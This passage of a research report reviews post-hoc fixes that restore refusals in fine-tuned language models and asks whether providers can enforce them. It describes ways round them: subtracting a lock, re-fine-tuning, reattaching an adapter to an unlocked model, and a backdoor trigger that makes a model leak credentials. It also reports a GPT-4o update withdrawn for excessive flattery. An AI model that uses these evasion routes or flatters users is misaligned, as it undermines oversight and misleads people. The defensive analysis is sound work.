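Antidote's benefit was modest. In the main test, Llama-2-7B learned to judge whether film reviews were positive, from datasets in which between none and half of the examples were harmful. Antidote lowered the average share of harmful answers from 73.52% to 60.88%, which is still unsafe by any ordinary standard, and reduced accuracy on the reviews by about two points. When the training data contained no harmful examples, Antidote did not help. The share of harmful answers was 52.30% without it and 52.90% with it. Pruning more weights made the model safer but less accurate at the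 customer's task. With a quarter of the weights removed, the share of harmful answers fell to 57.00%, but accuracy fell from about 95% to 80.05%.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, began with an even cruder repair. They added random noise to the weights of a fine-tuned model and found that it gave fewer harmful answers, but with enough noise to matter it also became bad at its task. They therefore looked for a change to the weights that would disrupt harmful answers in particular. Their method solves

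$$\max_{w}\ \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert \le \rho}\ \lambda\left[h(w+\varepsilon) - h(w)\right] - g(w)$$

The function $g(w)$ is the model's loss on the customer's data, the quantity that ordinary training reduces, and $h(w)$ is its loss on a set of harmful examples. A high loss on harmful examples means that the model gives their answers a low probability. The method looks for weights $w$ that suit the customer's task, together with a perturbation $\varepsilon$ that raises the harmful loss as much as possible. The limit $\rho$ keeps the perturbation small, and $\lambda$ sets how much safety counts against the task. At each training step the best perturbation is

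$$\varepsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert \nabla h(w) \rVert}$$

where the gradient $\nabla h(w)$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the harmful loss fastest. The provider adds the last perturbation to the weights once the training has finished.

Panacea is only partly post-hoc, because the provider applies the perturbation after fine-tuning but has to calculate it during fine-tuning. It therefore cannot repair a checkpoint that someone else trained. Most of the reduction in harmful answers comes from the perturbation itself. In a test where a tenth of the training data was harmful, models trained this way gave harmful answers to 44.3% of requests before the researchers added the perturbation and to 20.1% afterwards. Across datasets in which up to a fifth of the examples were harmful, the average rate of harmful answers was 40.3% with ordinary fine-tuning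 and 19.1% with Panacea, with no loss of accuracy on school maths problems.

Panacea gave weaker protection when the harmful material in the customer's data came from a different source than the examples the provider used to calculate the perturbation. With different sources and a tenth of the data harmful, it reduced harmful answers to the AdvBench requests from 84.81% to 41.73%. When both sets came from the same collection, it reduced them from 17.69% to 1.54%. The first result is probably the better guide to a real attack, because a provider can't know in advance what harmful data a customer will bring.

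*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and attaches a second, much smaller network to it, called a safe side network. This network uses the main model's activations to score how harmful each incoming request is, from 0 to 1. If the score exceeds 0.5, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual. The side network resembles an ordinary filter, except that its input is one particular model's internal representation of the request instead of the text.

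Training a side network for every customer would take too long, so Aliev and colleagues use a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. It needs a description of the fine-tuned model, which comes from running 50 sample prompts through the model and averaging the activations in each layer:

$$a_l = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} v_l(x_i)$$

Here $v_l(x_i)$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ after the last token of prompt $x_i$. The hypernetwork generates a side network from these averages in a single pass. To train it, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on 18 ordinary datasets each, trained a side network for every resulting model, and had the hypernetwork learn to reproduce those side networks. They tested it on models fine-tuned on four further datasets, then repeated the experiment with different test datasets until they had covered twelve.

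Fine-tuning raised the average share of harmful answers to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and the list of requests. With HyperSafe, the share stayed below 1% for every fine-tuned model, lower than for the original models, which gave harmful answers to around 4% of the requests on two of the three lists. Average accuracy on the customers' tasks fell by less than one point, although two of the twelve Llama models lost more than three. Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta with 12 billion weights, missed 6.5% of the AdvBench requests and 6.7% of those in HEx-PHI.

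These results are not directly comparable with those for Antidote and Panacea, because the experiments started from very different levels of harm. Wang and colleagues tested Antidote, Panacea and a third repair, Safe LoRA, under the same set-up. After ordinary fine-tuning on partly harmful data, three models that already had refusal training gave harmful answers to an average of 43.5% of requests. Antidote reduced this to 30.5% and Panacea to 23.7%. With Safe LoRA, which projects the fine-tuning changes onto directions associated with refusal training, the rate was 44.5%. Wang and colleagues were also testing their own method and had a reason to make it look good, but Antidote did better in their tests than in its original paper.

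### Repair time for one checkpoint

Zhu and colleagues compared SafetyLock with two ways of training the refusals back in. One was ordinary refusal training on 2,000 examples, and the other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a good answer to a request over a bad one. All three methods made the model about equally safe, with average harm scores of 1.03 or 1.04 on the five-point scale, but they took very different amounts of time.

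| Repair | Time per fine-tuned model | What the provider must prepare |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | 0.01 seconds | Safety directions from the original model, 2–10 minutes |
| HyperSafe | Under 1 minute | A hypernetwork, plus the 18 fine-tuned models and side networks it learns from |
| Antidote | About 2.4 minutes | Around 2,000 harmful examples |
| Refusal training | 779 seconds (13 minutes) | 2,000 refusal examples |
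| DPO | 7,622 seconds (2 hours 7 minutes) | The same examples, plus harmful answers from the fine-tuned model |

All the times are for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, but the research groups used different hardware, so only the large differences matter. None of the times includes testing the repaired model, which would take far longer than 0.01 seconds. Panacea has no separate repair time because its extra computation happens during fine-tuning, where every step needs three gradient calculations instead of one.

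### Does safety have its own place in the model?

A quick repair of this sort is easier to explain if safety sits in a separate part of the model, where a lock can change it without disturbing other abilities. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights and did not find one.

They began by subtracting the weights of the raw model from those of its refusal-trained version. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks this difference down into directions and ranks them by how much of the change each accounts for. If the columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ directions, then

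$$P_k = U_k U_k^{\top}$$

is a projection. Multiplying a later fine-tuning update by $P_k$ keeps only the part that lies along those directions, and multiplying it by $I - P_k$ removes that part. If the top directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should lie along them more than maths training does. Removing them from an update should also make the model less harmful without making it worse at maths.

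Neither prediction held. Harmful updates and maths updates had the same share along the top directions. Keeping only those directions preserved more of an update's effect than keeping random ones, but this was true for both harmfulness and mathematical skill. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on maths data in which 20% of the examples were harmful, and removed the top directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. They concluded that the top directions are those in which training has a large effect, whatever it teaches.

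Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether safety lies along other directions that this method misses by measuring how much the main directions of different updates overlap. Harmful training and refusal training push safety in opposite ways, so if there were a dedicated safety region, their updates should overlap strongly. Instead, harmful updates overlapped most with updates from maths training. In a similar test, the activations for harmful prompts from two collections sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those for maths questions.

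This evidence is strongest against locks that project weight updates, and it fits the failure of Safe LoRA in Wang and colleagues' comparison. It also fits a result in the Antidote paper. Huang and colleagues normally chose which weights to prune by running harmful text through the model. When they used harmless text instead, the share of harmful answers rose from 67.35% to 68.48%. Most of the benefit came from removing weights that matter for text in general, and only about one percentage point came from targeting harmful text.

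The criticism applies less to SafetyLock. Two groups of activations can vary along the same directions and still have different averages, like two separate clusters of dots on one sheet of paper. SafetyLock uses only the difference between the averages, in a few dozen heads chosen because a probe could separate the groups there. Ponkshe and colleagues compared prompts using whole layers, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared responses. The results from Ponkshe and colleagues therefore don't rule out a useful safety direction, but they suggest that pushing along it will affect other behaviour too. HyperSafe depends even less on separation, because its side network only has to recognise a harmful request and does not change how the main model works.

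Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) present contrary evidence in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They studied gradients, the directions in which a single training step would move the weights, in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The gradients for refusal training were concentrated in a few directions, while those for maths and programming spread over many more. The two often conflicted, which would explain why ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety. One example was enough to estimate the main safety direction. Their defence uses this during fine-tuning to remove the part of each step that conflicts with safety. They report that it restores nearly all of the original safety and maintains performance on the customer's task.

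The two findings can both be true, since safety may depend on a small number of directions that other abilities also use. A lock's usefulness then depends on how much it harms those abilities when it acts on the shared directions, and the evidence on this is mixed. Aliev and colleagues tested OneShot, a repair that retrains a fine-tuned model on a single safety example. That one example was enough to restore refusals in the Llama-3-8B models, reducing harmful answers to between 0.4% and 2.3% on average. But average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.0%. Some models lost no accuracy, while one that answered science questions dropped from 86.6% to 18.8%.

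### What the experiments leave out

HyperSafe has the best results of the four locks, but it was also given the mildest test. All 22 of its datasets are ordinary ones such as news classification and school maths, so Aliev and colleagues did not try it on a model deliberately trained to be harmful. The other three papers included harmful training data in their tests. None of the four papers reports a main experiment on a model with a secret trigger phrase, like the one Qi and colleagues built in 2023.

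The tests also provide little evidence about excessive refusal. HyperSafe refuses more than the original models did, and its developers measured the effect on usefulness through accuracy on the customers' tasks. Few questions in a news or maths dataset sound dangerous, so a lock could score perfectly on school maths and still wrongly refuse a pharmacist's question about lethal doses.

The largest omission is that none of the papers tests whether the lock survives later changes to the model. In each paper, the researchers apply the lock to a fine-tuned model and then send it harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues added manipulative prompts, but none of the researchers tested an attacker who could change the weights again, subtract the correction or disconnect the side network. They also didn't test what happens when a customer without harmful intent returns with new data and fine-tunes the locked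 model a second time.

For a hosted service, this is a reasonable test, and the Antidote and Panacea papers explicitly assume that the provider runs the model on its own servers. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that someone who obtained a locked model's weights or activations could work out how to unlock it.

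## Why a lock binds only while someone else controls the checkpoint

The weakness that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in SafetyLock applies to every post-hoc lock, however well it does in tests. A lock works only if someone applies it to a copy of the model and that copy is the one that runs. The argument has four premises:

1. A lock changes one copy of a model at one time.
2. What a model does depends on the copy that runs.
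3. Someone who holds the weights can keep an unlocked copy, decline the lock or change the model again afterwards.
4. Some people who hold weights want the safeguards gone.

It follows that a lock can hold against an unwilling user only if someone else decides which copy answers that user's requests.

Premises 1 and 2 follow from the fact that a checkpoint is a file. Adding SafetyLock's correction to one file doesn't change any other file. A lock that acts while the model is running, such as HyperSafe's side network, has no effect on machines that don't run the extra program.

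The thousands of altered models on Hugging Face support premise 4. Casper and colleagues add that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Of the three actions it lists, keeping an old file and declining an edit take no effort, while changing a locked model takes some work. A better lock could in principle make that work harder. Casper and colleagues believe that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make this difficult. That difficulty matters only to someone who has no unlocked copy.

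### The argument in numbers

Suppose a model scores a harmful request and refuses when the score is above zero. Fine-tuning lowers the score to −0.4, so the model complies. A lock then adds 1.0, which raises the score to 0.6, and the model refuses again. Whether it keeps refusing depends on who controls the checkpoint.

| Situation | Who decides which copy runs | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
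| The provider hosts the locked copy | Provider | −0.4 + 1.0 = 0.6 | Refusal |
| The user downloads the locked copy | User | 0.6 at first, then whatever the user makes it | Refusal until the user lowers the score by more than 0.6 |
| The user fine-tuned a downloaded model | User | −0.4 | Compliance, because nobody applied the lock |

When the model runs on the provider's servers, the user can reword the request to try to get a lower score, but cannot change the 1.0. If a rewording works, the provider can increase the correction.

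A user who downloads the locked copy can subtract the correction to return the score to −0.4, or fine-tune the model until the score falls below zero. A larger correction helps against further fine-tuning, because a correction of 3.0 instead of 1.0 starts the score at 2.6, so it has further to fall. But it doesn't help against subtraction, because subtracting 3.0 is as easy as subtracting 1.0. A correction can also be too large to be useful, as SafetyLock became less effective when its developers raised its strength too far.

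The user who fine-tuned a downloaded model would score −0.4 whatever the lock's size or quality, even if the lock were perfect.

A real model has no single refusal score, and a correction inside a network doesn't simply add to the result. But the outcomes in the table don't depend on those details, because they follow from who holds which copy.

The same reasoning limits what the success rates of locks can tell a developer. If a share $q$ of all harmful requests goes to unlocked copies, the share that gets a harmful answer is

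$$h = (1-q)\,h_{\text{locked}} + q\,h_{\text{unlocked}}$$

In Zhu and colleagues' test of Llama-3-8B after explicitly harmful fine-tuning, the harmfulness rate was 70.01% without the lock and 3.33% with it. If one harmful request in ten went to an unlocked copy, 10.0% of all harmful requests would get harmful answers. A perfect lock would reduce this only to 7.0%. On a hosted service, the share of harmful requests that go to an unlocked copy, $q$, is zero if the host has locked every copy it serves. Once the weights are public, the people making harmful requests choose $q$.

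### Users who want the lock

No one else needs to control the checkpoint when the people who hold the weights want to keep the lock. If a company fine-tunes a downloaded model into a tutor for schools and finds that the model has become less safe, the company has good reason to apply a lock and keep it, even though it could remove the lock at any time.

Like OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise in joint guidance that firms may have to add their own safeguards to open-weight models, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A post-hoc lock is one such safeguard.

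A firm does have to know that it has the right file. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they ran the altered model through a coding tool, the model leaked a project's credentials once the trigger appeared. Someone could publish a model like this and call it safe or locked.

Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise checking a cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file is the one its publisher released. They don't consider testing a substitute, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A signature protects users who check it from a swapped file, but users who don't want to check it can ignore it.

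### Hosts, thieves and returning customers

A developer's open model may reach private users through a host that runs it for them. OpenAI tells users of gpt-oss that they can run it on their own machines, in the cloud or through Hugging Face's services. A host can lock its own copy, and the lock then applies to everyone who sends requests to that host.

Customers who get a refusal from a host can still run an open model themselves, which is easy with one as small as gpt-oss-20b. A lock on a model that needs a rack of data-centre processors would probably stop more people, because few could run it at home, but customers could still go to a competing host that hasn't applied a lock. How much control a host has over an open model therefore depends on how hard it is to get the same model elsewhere.

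A developer can also lose control of a checkpoint it meant to restrict. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) cites Meta's LLaMA 1, released in March 2023, as an example of how hard it is to enforce limits on who may use a model's weights. If the restrictions fail, the model may effectively be public.

If someone steals the weights, the offline version of SafetyLock protects them slightly better than the online version. The offline version is saved in the checkpoint, so the thief would have to remove the lock. The online version isn't saved there, so a thief who copied only the checkpoint would have an unlocked model from the start. The offline version doesn't help if the thief also finds the original checkpoint stored beside the locked one.

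Suppose a customer returns to a fine-tuning API with new data, and the second round of fine-tuning lowers the score from 0.6 to −0.4. The provider still holds the checkpoint, so it can add another 1.0 and restore the refusal. But if the second round lowers the score to −1.4, the same correction leaves it at −0.4 and the model still complies. The provider can repair the model in either case, but it has to test the model to know whether the repair worked.

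A user who wants to keep the lock can also damage it by fine-tuning a locked copy at home. This user needs to notice the damage and lock the model again, which they can do without anyone else controlling the checkpoint.

The hardest case for the argument is a developer that fine-tunes and locks a model privately, then publishes only the locked version. Nobody outside has an unlocked copy, so a user who doesn't want the lock has to change the locked model. The argument then depends on the lock's tamper resistance, meaning how much effort that change takes. The offline version of SafetyLock doesn't appear to require much, because the lock is a fixed addition to a few lists of numbers. If the original model is also public, a user can instead fine-tune it without the lock.

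### Withdrawing a faulty version

A developer that controls the checkpoint can also correct mistakes it discovers after release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timeline for a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as expected.

Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days, and users didn't have to install anything or agree to the change.

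The fault was excessive flattery, unrelated to customers' fine-tuning, but OpenAI still relied on what a post-hoc lock requires, the power to decide which version of the model users get. It needed that power because its tests had missed the problem. The evaluations before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

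OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that it can neither add safeguards to the released models nor revoke access to them. If someone invented a perfect lock for gpt-oss next year, OpenAI could publish a locked version, but only people who wanted the lock would switch to it.

### Splitting the model between user and owner

Some arrangements give users part of a model, or a version that runs only under certain conditions. Casper and colleagues discuss three: split deployment, weights locked to particular hardware, and encrypted inference. They don't count these as open-weight releases, because the user can't run the full model independently, but they consider them possible steps towards one. During such a step, the developer can watch how people use the model and improve its safeguards before publishing the weights.

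In split inference, a user's device runs a small first part of the model, and a remote server runs the rest. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) lists protection of the owner's intellectual property among the benefits, since most of the weights stay on the server. The owner can apply a lock to the server's part, change that part or switch it off.

The main drawback is delay, because a language model writes one token at a time and every token has to pass through both parts. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) measured this with Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. The user's machine ran the first two layers and the last two, and a rented server ran the 28 in between. A network delay of 80 to 100 milliseconds per round trip limits ordinary generation to roughly 8 to 11 tokens per second.

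Cunningham reduced the number of round trips by having the system guess several tokens ahead and check them together. If a round trip yields $a$ tokens on average, takes $t_{\text{net}}$ on the network and needs another $t_{\text{fixed}}$ for everything else, the speed is

$$v = \frac{a}{t_{\text{net}} + t_{\text{fixed}}}$$

In his tests, $a$ was only about 1.25, and the speed was about 9 tokens per second with an 80-millisecond delay. That implies a fixed time of about 59 milliseconds. A faster network with a 20-millisecond delay would then allow about 16 tokens per second, which fits his projection of 15 to 19. That is usable for a chat, but a model on a single machine has no network delay.

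Cunningham designed the system to protect the user from the server, and the user's machine runs the last layers. A user who wants to avoid refusals might therefore be able to lower the refusal score after the server has raised it. Cunningham did not test this, because his experiments were about privacy. A developer that wants control has to protect the server's part of the model from the user, so it would have reason to run the last layers on the server instead.

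Privacy also makes it harder for the owner to spot misuse. The server receives activations instead of text, so an ordinary text filter won't work on them. The text also becomes harder to recover as the user's machine runs more layers before sending its results. In Cunningham's tests, someone with access to the server's data could recover about 59% of the user's tokens when the user's machine ran two layers, and about 35% when it ran eight.

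The user may also try to replace the missing part. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can reconstruct hidden layers or train substitutes that imitate them, and that small hidden portions are easy to reconstruct. It is not well understood how much harder this becomes as the model grows or as more of it stays hidden. A cautious developer would keep a large share hidden, but the arrangement is then much like an ordinary hosted service with added delay. Splitting a model whose full weights are already public gives the developer no control.

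### Tying the weights to hardware

Hardware locking gives the user all the weights, but in a form that works properly only on approved machines. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) distinguish soft locks from hard ones in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*. A soft lock makes the model slower or less accurate on other machines, for example by training it to perform badly when someone compresses it into a number format that the approved chip doesn't use. They estimate that breaking a soft lock takes about the same resources as fine-tuning the model.

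A hard lock scrambles the weights with a fingerprint of the approved device. The device unscrambles them as it runs the model, and without the fingerprint the file is useless. One fingerprint comes from counting the clock cycles a graphics processor takes to add numbers repeatedly. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. Processors of the same design can share it, as the GeForce RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000 did, so it would tie a model to a family of chips. Another fingerprint uses tiny physical differences between individual memory chips, and Clifford and colleagues judge it infeasible to reverse-engineer without the device.

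They say that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own. They also assume that the attacker has the locked weights but not the approved machine. That is reasonable for a thief or a competitor, but a user who doesn't want a safety lock usually owns an approved machine. A lock that restricts where a model runs does not by itself control the model's output or stop the machine's owner from changing the model.

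To restrict the owner as well, the hardware would have to keep the weights hidden while using them and reject altered versions. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields data and programs from the rest of the machine. Of the ten AI processors Clifford and colleagues compared, only NVIDIA's H100 and H200 had one. This protection takes computing time. Cunningham describes SecureInfer, which runs only the sensitive operations in the protected area and leaves the rest to ordinary graphics processors. This gave 3.7 times the throughput of running everything in the protected area.

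Hardware locks make most sense where someone trustworthy already manages the machine. Clifford and colleagues suggest tying a diagnostic model to a specific MRI scanner, so that hospitals use it only on calibrated equipment. Casper and colleagues consider such uses niche. They argue that requiring specialised hardware may exclude developers with few resources, and that the infrastructure would be hard to maintain while models and their tools keep changing.

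### Running an encrypted model

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the refusal example, a computer could add an encrypted 1.0 to an encrypted −0.4 and get an encrypted 0.6, without exposing any of the three values. Casper and colleagues imagine a developer that publishes an encrypted model but remains the only party able to encrypt inputs for it. Users would have the file and run the model themselves, but they would have to send every request through the developer first.

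The developer would presumably have to decrypt the answers too, because a user with the key to the answers could also decrypt the weights. The developer could then refuse requests, filter answers or end the service, much as it can with a model on its own servers.

Casper and colleagues doubt that this is practical for frontier models, since the frameworks they cite can handle only tens of millions of weights. Other recent work has handled much larger models, but very slowly. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3-8B on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. The first token of the answer took 43 seconds on eight NVIDIA B200 processors. On a single B200 it took 241 seconds, about 12,000 times as long as the 0.02 seconds it takes without encryption.

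Writing a whole answer is harder still, because the machine has to choose each token and feed it back into the model while the token stays encrypted. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, did this with GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. On an H100, processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds, and each new token then took 544 seconds. Encrypted numbers allow only a limited number of multiplications before they need a slow refreshing step called a bootstrap. For Llama-3-8B with a context of 32 tokens, Kanpak and Unat project 0.44 hours of bootstraps per token. At that rate, the bootstraps for a 130-token answer, about a hundred words, would take more than two days.

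Both systems hide the user's request from the server, but the server holds the weights unencrypted, so neither does what Casper and colleagues describe. Encrypting the weights as well would probably take more storage. Jayashankar and colleagues cut the storage for Llama-3-8B's encoded weights from 112 TB to 982 GB by exploiting repeated patterns in them, and properly encrypted weights have no visible patterns to exploit.

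Encryption also hides numbers without preventing changes to them. Jayashankar and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee that whoever runs the computation runs it correctly. An unwilling user could in principle subtract 1.0 from an encrypted score without reading it. Finding the right place to subtract would be much harder without seeing the weights, but a developer would still need some way to verify the computation.

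### Publishing the weights but keeping a key

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes releasing all of a model's weights while keeping some abilities behind a secret key. The key lists attention heads and other small units to swap between layers, which rearranges about 5% of the weights. Without the key, the model works as an ordinary public model. Anyone with the key can make the swaps and get a model with additional abilities.

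A developer can't add a keyed arrangement to a finished model, because rearranging the model's weights would destroy what it has learned. El Feghali and colleagues instead train the public and keyed arrangements from the beginning, which they say can add as little as about 5% to the computation required. They then fine-tune the movable weights on private data in the keyed arrangement, while penalizing changes to how the public arrangement behaves.

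El Feghali and colleagues tested models with 180 million and 650 million weights. The smaller model learned 400 invented biographical facts and recalled all of them with the key and none without it. After training on Spanish text, the larger model improved at predicting Spanish only in its keyed arrangement. The researchers used these tasks as stand-ins because models this small can't be meaningfully tested for dangerous abilities.

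They report that the mechanism resists attempts to extract the private abilities by fine-tuning. If that holds for larger models, a developer could publish weights and still control part of what they do. The developer would have to guard the key as closely as others guard a checkpoint, because it couldn't withdraw the keyed abilities once the key leaked. The key protects only what the developer put behind it, so anyone could still fine-tune the public arrangement to remove its refusals or teach it something new.

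### The claim that survives

A post-hoc lock, which is added to a model that can already do harm, can hold against an unwilling user only while someone else controls the checkpoint. This assumes that the user could otherwise get a copy and run it, and that changing a locked copy remains feasible. Other kinds of safeguards may not need this control, and users who want a lock can put one on their own copies. Control alone doesn't make a model safe. OpenAI controlled GPT-4o throughout April 2025 and still served the faulty version for several days.

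## Proprietary models: what the host can do, and the burden of serving every checkpoint

A provider that keeps a proprietary model's weights decides which copy answers each request, so it has the control that a lock depends on. For example, the firm that wants to turn plain-English questions into database queries could use its dataset to create a customised checkpoint through a fine-tuning API, either from OpenAI or from Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service.

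### From the dataset to a running model

The firm uploads a file of example conversations with the answers the model should learn to give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. Qi and colleagues used only ten harmful examples in their 2023 attack, but since the guide allows files that small, a small file is no sign of bad intent.

Azure checks training files for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm before fine-tuning starts, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If the check finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. The customer isn't charged and can try again with different data, but can't change the thresholds. OpenAI also rejects some files. In *Fine-tuning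 blocked*, a thread on its customer forum, a customer describes getting the error "unsafe training file" for data that seemed clean and within the rules.

Reinforcement fine-tuning gives the provider less training data to check. The customer supplies prompts and a grader that scores answers, but no example answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. To spot a harmful job, the provider would have to work out which answers the grader rewards. OpenAI offers the method only for o4-mini, according to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide.

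Fine-tuning takes minutes or hours. OpenAI saves a full checkpoint after each pass through the data and keeps the last three, so one job can leave three usable models. This lets customers go back to an earlier checkpoint if the model has begun to memorise its examples. They can also start a new job from a model they fine-tuned earlier. Microsoft says that pausing a job on Azure produces a checkpoint, which the customer can use once it passes a safety evaluation.

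After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, threats, self-harm, sexual content involving minors, propaganda and advice on committing crimes. If the model misses the pass threshold for any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which category it failed. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the finished model and checks for the same four kinds of harm that it looks for in the dataset. A customer whose model fails doesn't pay for the training.

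Neither guide gives the thresholds or the number of test requests, so an outsider can't tell how unsafe a model may be and still pass. OpenAI's test categories cover at least some of the subjects on which Qi and colleagues' fine-tuned models complied most often. Microsoft doesn't mention two of those subjects, fraud and malware, in its four categories, so a model could start writing scam messages on request and still pass, unless Microsoft tests for more than it lists.

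### The step that nobody reports

A failed test would be a natural time to apply a lock, because the provider holds the checkpoint, knows that it is unsafe, and could add a correction in a fraction of a second. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft mentions a lock in its account of its safety checks, though a provider could use one without telling anyone. Both companies stop the model and leave the customer to change the dataset and train again.

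Rejecting the model is simpler for the provider than repairing it, because the provider isn't then responsible for a repair's side effects, but it is harder on an honest customer. If the database firm's model fails on self-harm, the firm won't find anything about self-harm in its data, because ordinary examples are enough to weaken refusals. OpenAI suggests using its published rules for model behaviour to find areas where more training data would help. The firm might have to write refusal examples for a subject unrelated to its business, then pay for another round of training.

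A model that passes can be deployed. According to Microsoft, Azure charges for every hour the model is deployed, even if no one uses it. If no requests arrive for 15 days, Azure deletes the deployment but keeps the checkpoint, which the customer can redeploy at any time. Microsoft also offers a content filter for models that it hosts and customers reach through an API. If switched on, the filter screens prompts and answers in real time.

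The provider can stop serving a checkpoint at any time because it runs the only copy. OpenAI promises on its *Deprecations* page to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but allows for faster retirement if safety or compliance requires it. Microsoft says that requests to a model return an error after Azure retires it. The two companies' fine-tuning guides don't describe a procedure for suspending a single customised model that passed its test and later proved harmful, although nothing technical prevents this.

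| Step | OpenAI | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the dataset | Customers report rejected files | Documented, with four categories |
| Testing the finished model | Documented, with 13 categories | Documented, with four categories |
| Applying a post-hoc lock | Possible, not documented | Possible, not documented |
| Filtering requests and answers | Possible, not part of the fine-tuning guide | Documented, if the filter is on |
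| Suspending one customised model | Possible, not part of the fine-tuning guide | Possible, not part of the fine-tuning guide |
| Retiring the model | Documented | Documented |

Less is public about the safety steps at Google and Amazon. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on risks from advanced technology, compared the large AI developers. It listed five Gemini models that customers could fine-tune through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI, and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, that they could fine-tune through Amazon Bedrock. It noted that safety mitigations were in place in both cases but did not describe them, so the comparison does not show whether either service screens data, tests finished models or applies a lock.

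A provider that keeps its most capable models out of its fine-tuning service limits the damage from any attack that its tests miss. Claude 3 Haiku was older and smaller than Anthropic's best model at the time, so removing its refusals would expose only the information a small model contains. OpenAI offered fine-tuning for three versions of GPT-4.1 and for o4-mini when its flagship was GPT-5. Google, however, included its flagship, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

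### Why control is not enough

In 2025, auditors removed the refusals from fine-tunable models of three large providers, despite the providers' moderation. A provider that controls the checkpoint can block a dataset or withdraw a model, but it first has to recognise that something is wrong.

When Microsoft announced fine-tuning for GPT-4, it wrote that one reason for its checks was to stop bad actors from "intentionally trying to adapt powerful models for malicious outcomes". Testing the finished model is an improvement on reading the data alone. Qi and colleagues' ten identity-shifting examples got past every filter, but a test like OpenAI's would very probably catch the resulting model, because it measures the model's behaviour, however innocent the data looks.

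Their model with a secret trigger phrase has a 4.2% harmfulness rate on plain requests, which is all that a test without the phrase would measure. Whether that rate is high enough to fail the test depends on the unpublished thresholds. A provider is more likely to catch this model in use, when the customer sends the phrase and a filter checks the answer.

An honest customer needs to know which category failed, but an attacker can use the same test results to learn what to hide better, and Azure does not charge for failed attempts. A provider could limit attempts or review accounts that fail repeatedly.

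This is the best argument for locking every customised model, including those that pass the provider's test. A provider that locks only the models that fail still depends on the test to find them. With SafetyLock, the provider could lock every copy without guessing which customers are hostile. The lock would be imperfect, since it worked less well on Mistral-Large-2, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test it on a model with a secret trigger. The provider would therefore also need filters and monitoring to deal with what the lock misses.

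### Services that hand over the weights

A fine-tuning service for an open-weight model can let the customer download the fine-tuned model. Before releasing it, the provider can screen the dataset, test the model and refuse the download. Once the customer has the file, the provider can no longer filter requests, suspend the model or replace a faulty lock.

The customer may need to download only a LoRA adapter, because the original weights are already public. This is a problem for locks that edit the original weights. Suppose a host adds SafetyLock's correction to its own copy of the public model and stores each customer's adapter separately. A customer who downloads the adapter and attaches it to the ordinary public model gets the customised model without the lock.

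Screening is also weaker in such a service because a customer whose data it rejects can train the same public model elsewhere. Screening matters most for very large models, which few customers can train on their own hardware, but even then it only delays someone who can find a less careful service.

### The work of locking 10,000 checkpoints

A provider that keeps the weights has to maintain every customised model it serves. Zhu and colleagues suggest that each original model may have tens of thousands of fine-tuned versions. The only public figure from a provider is in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, where a Microsoft employee writing as davevoutila (2026) mentioned "hundreds of customers" for the two models. One customer can have many versions, so this doesn't give the number of checkpoints, and 10,000 is a guess at what a large provider might have.

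Zhu and colleagues measured how long three repairs took for one fine-tuned copy of Llama-3-8B. Multiplying by 10,000 gives the following totals.

| Repair | One checkpoint | 10,000 checkpoints, one after another |
|---|---|---|
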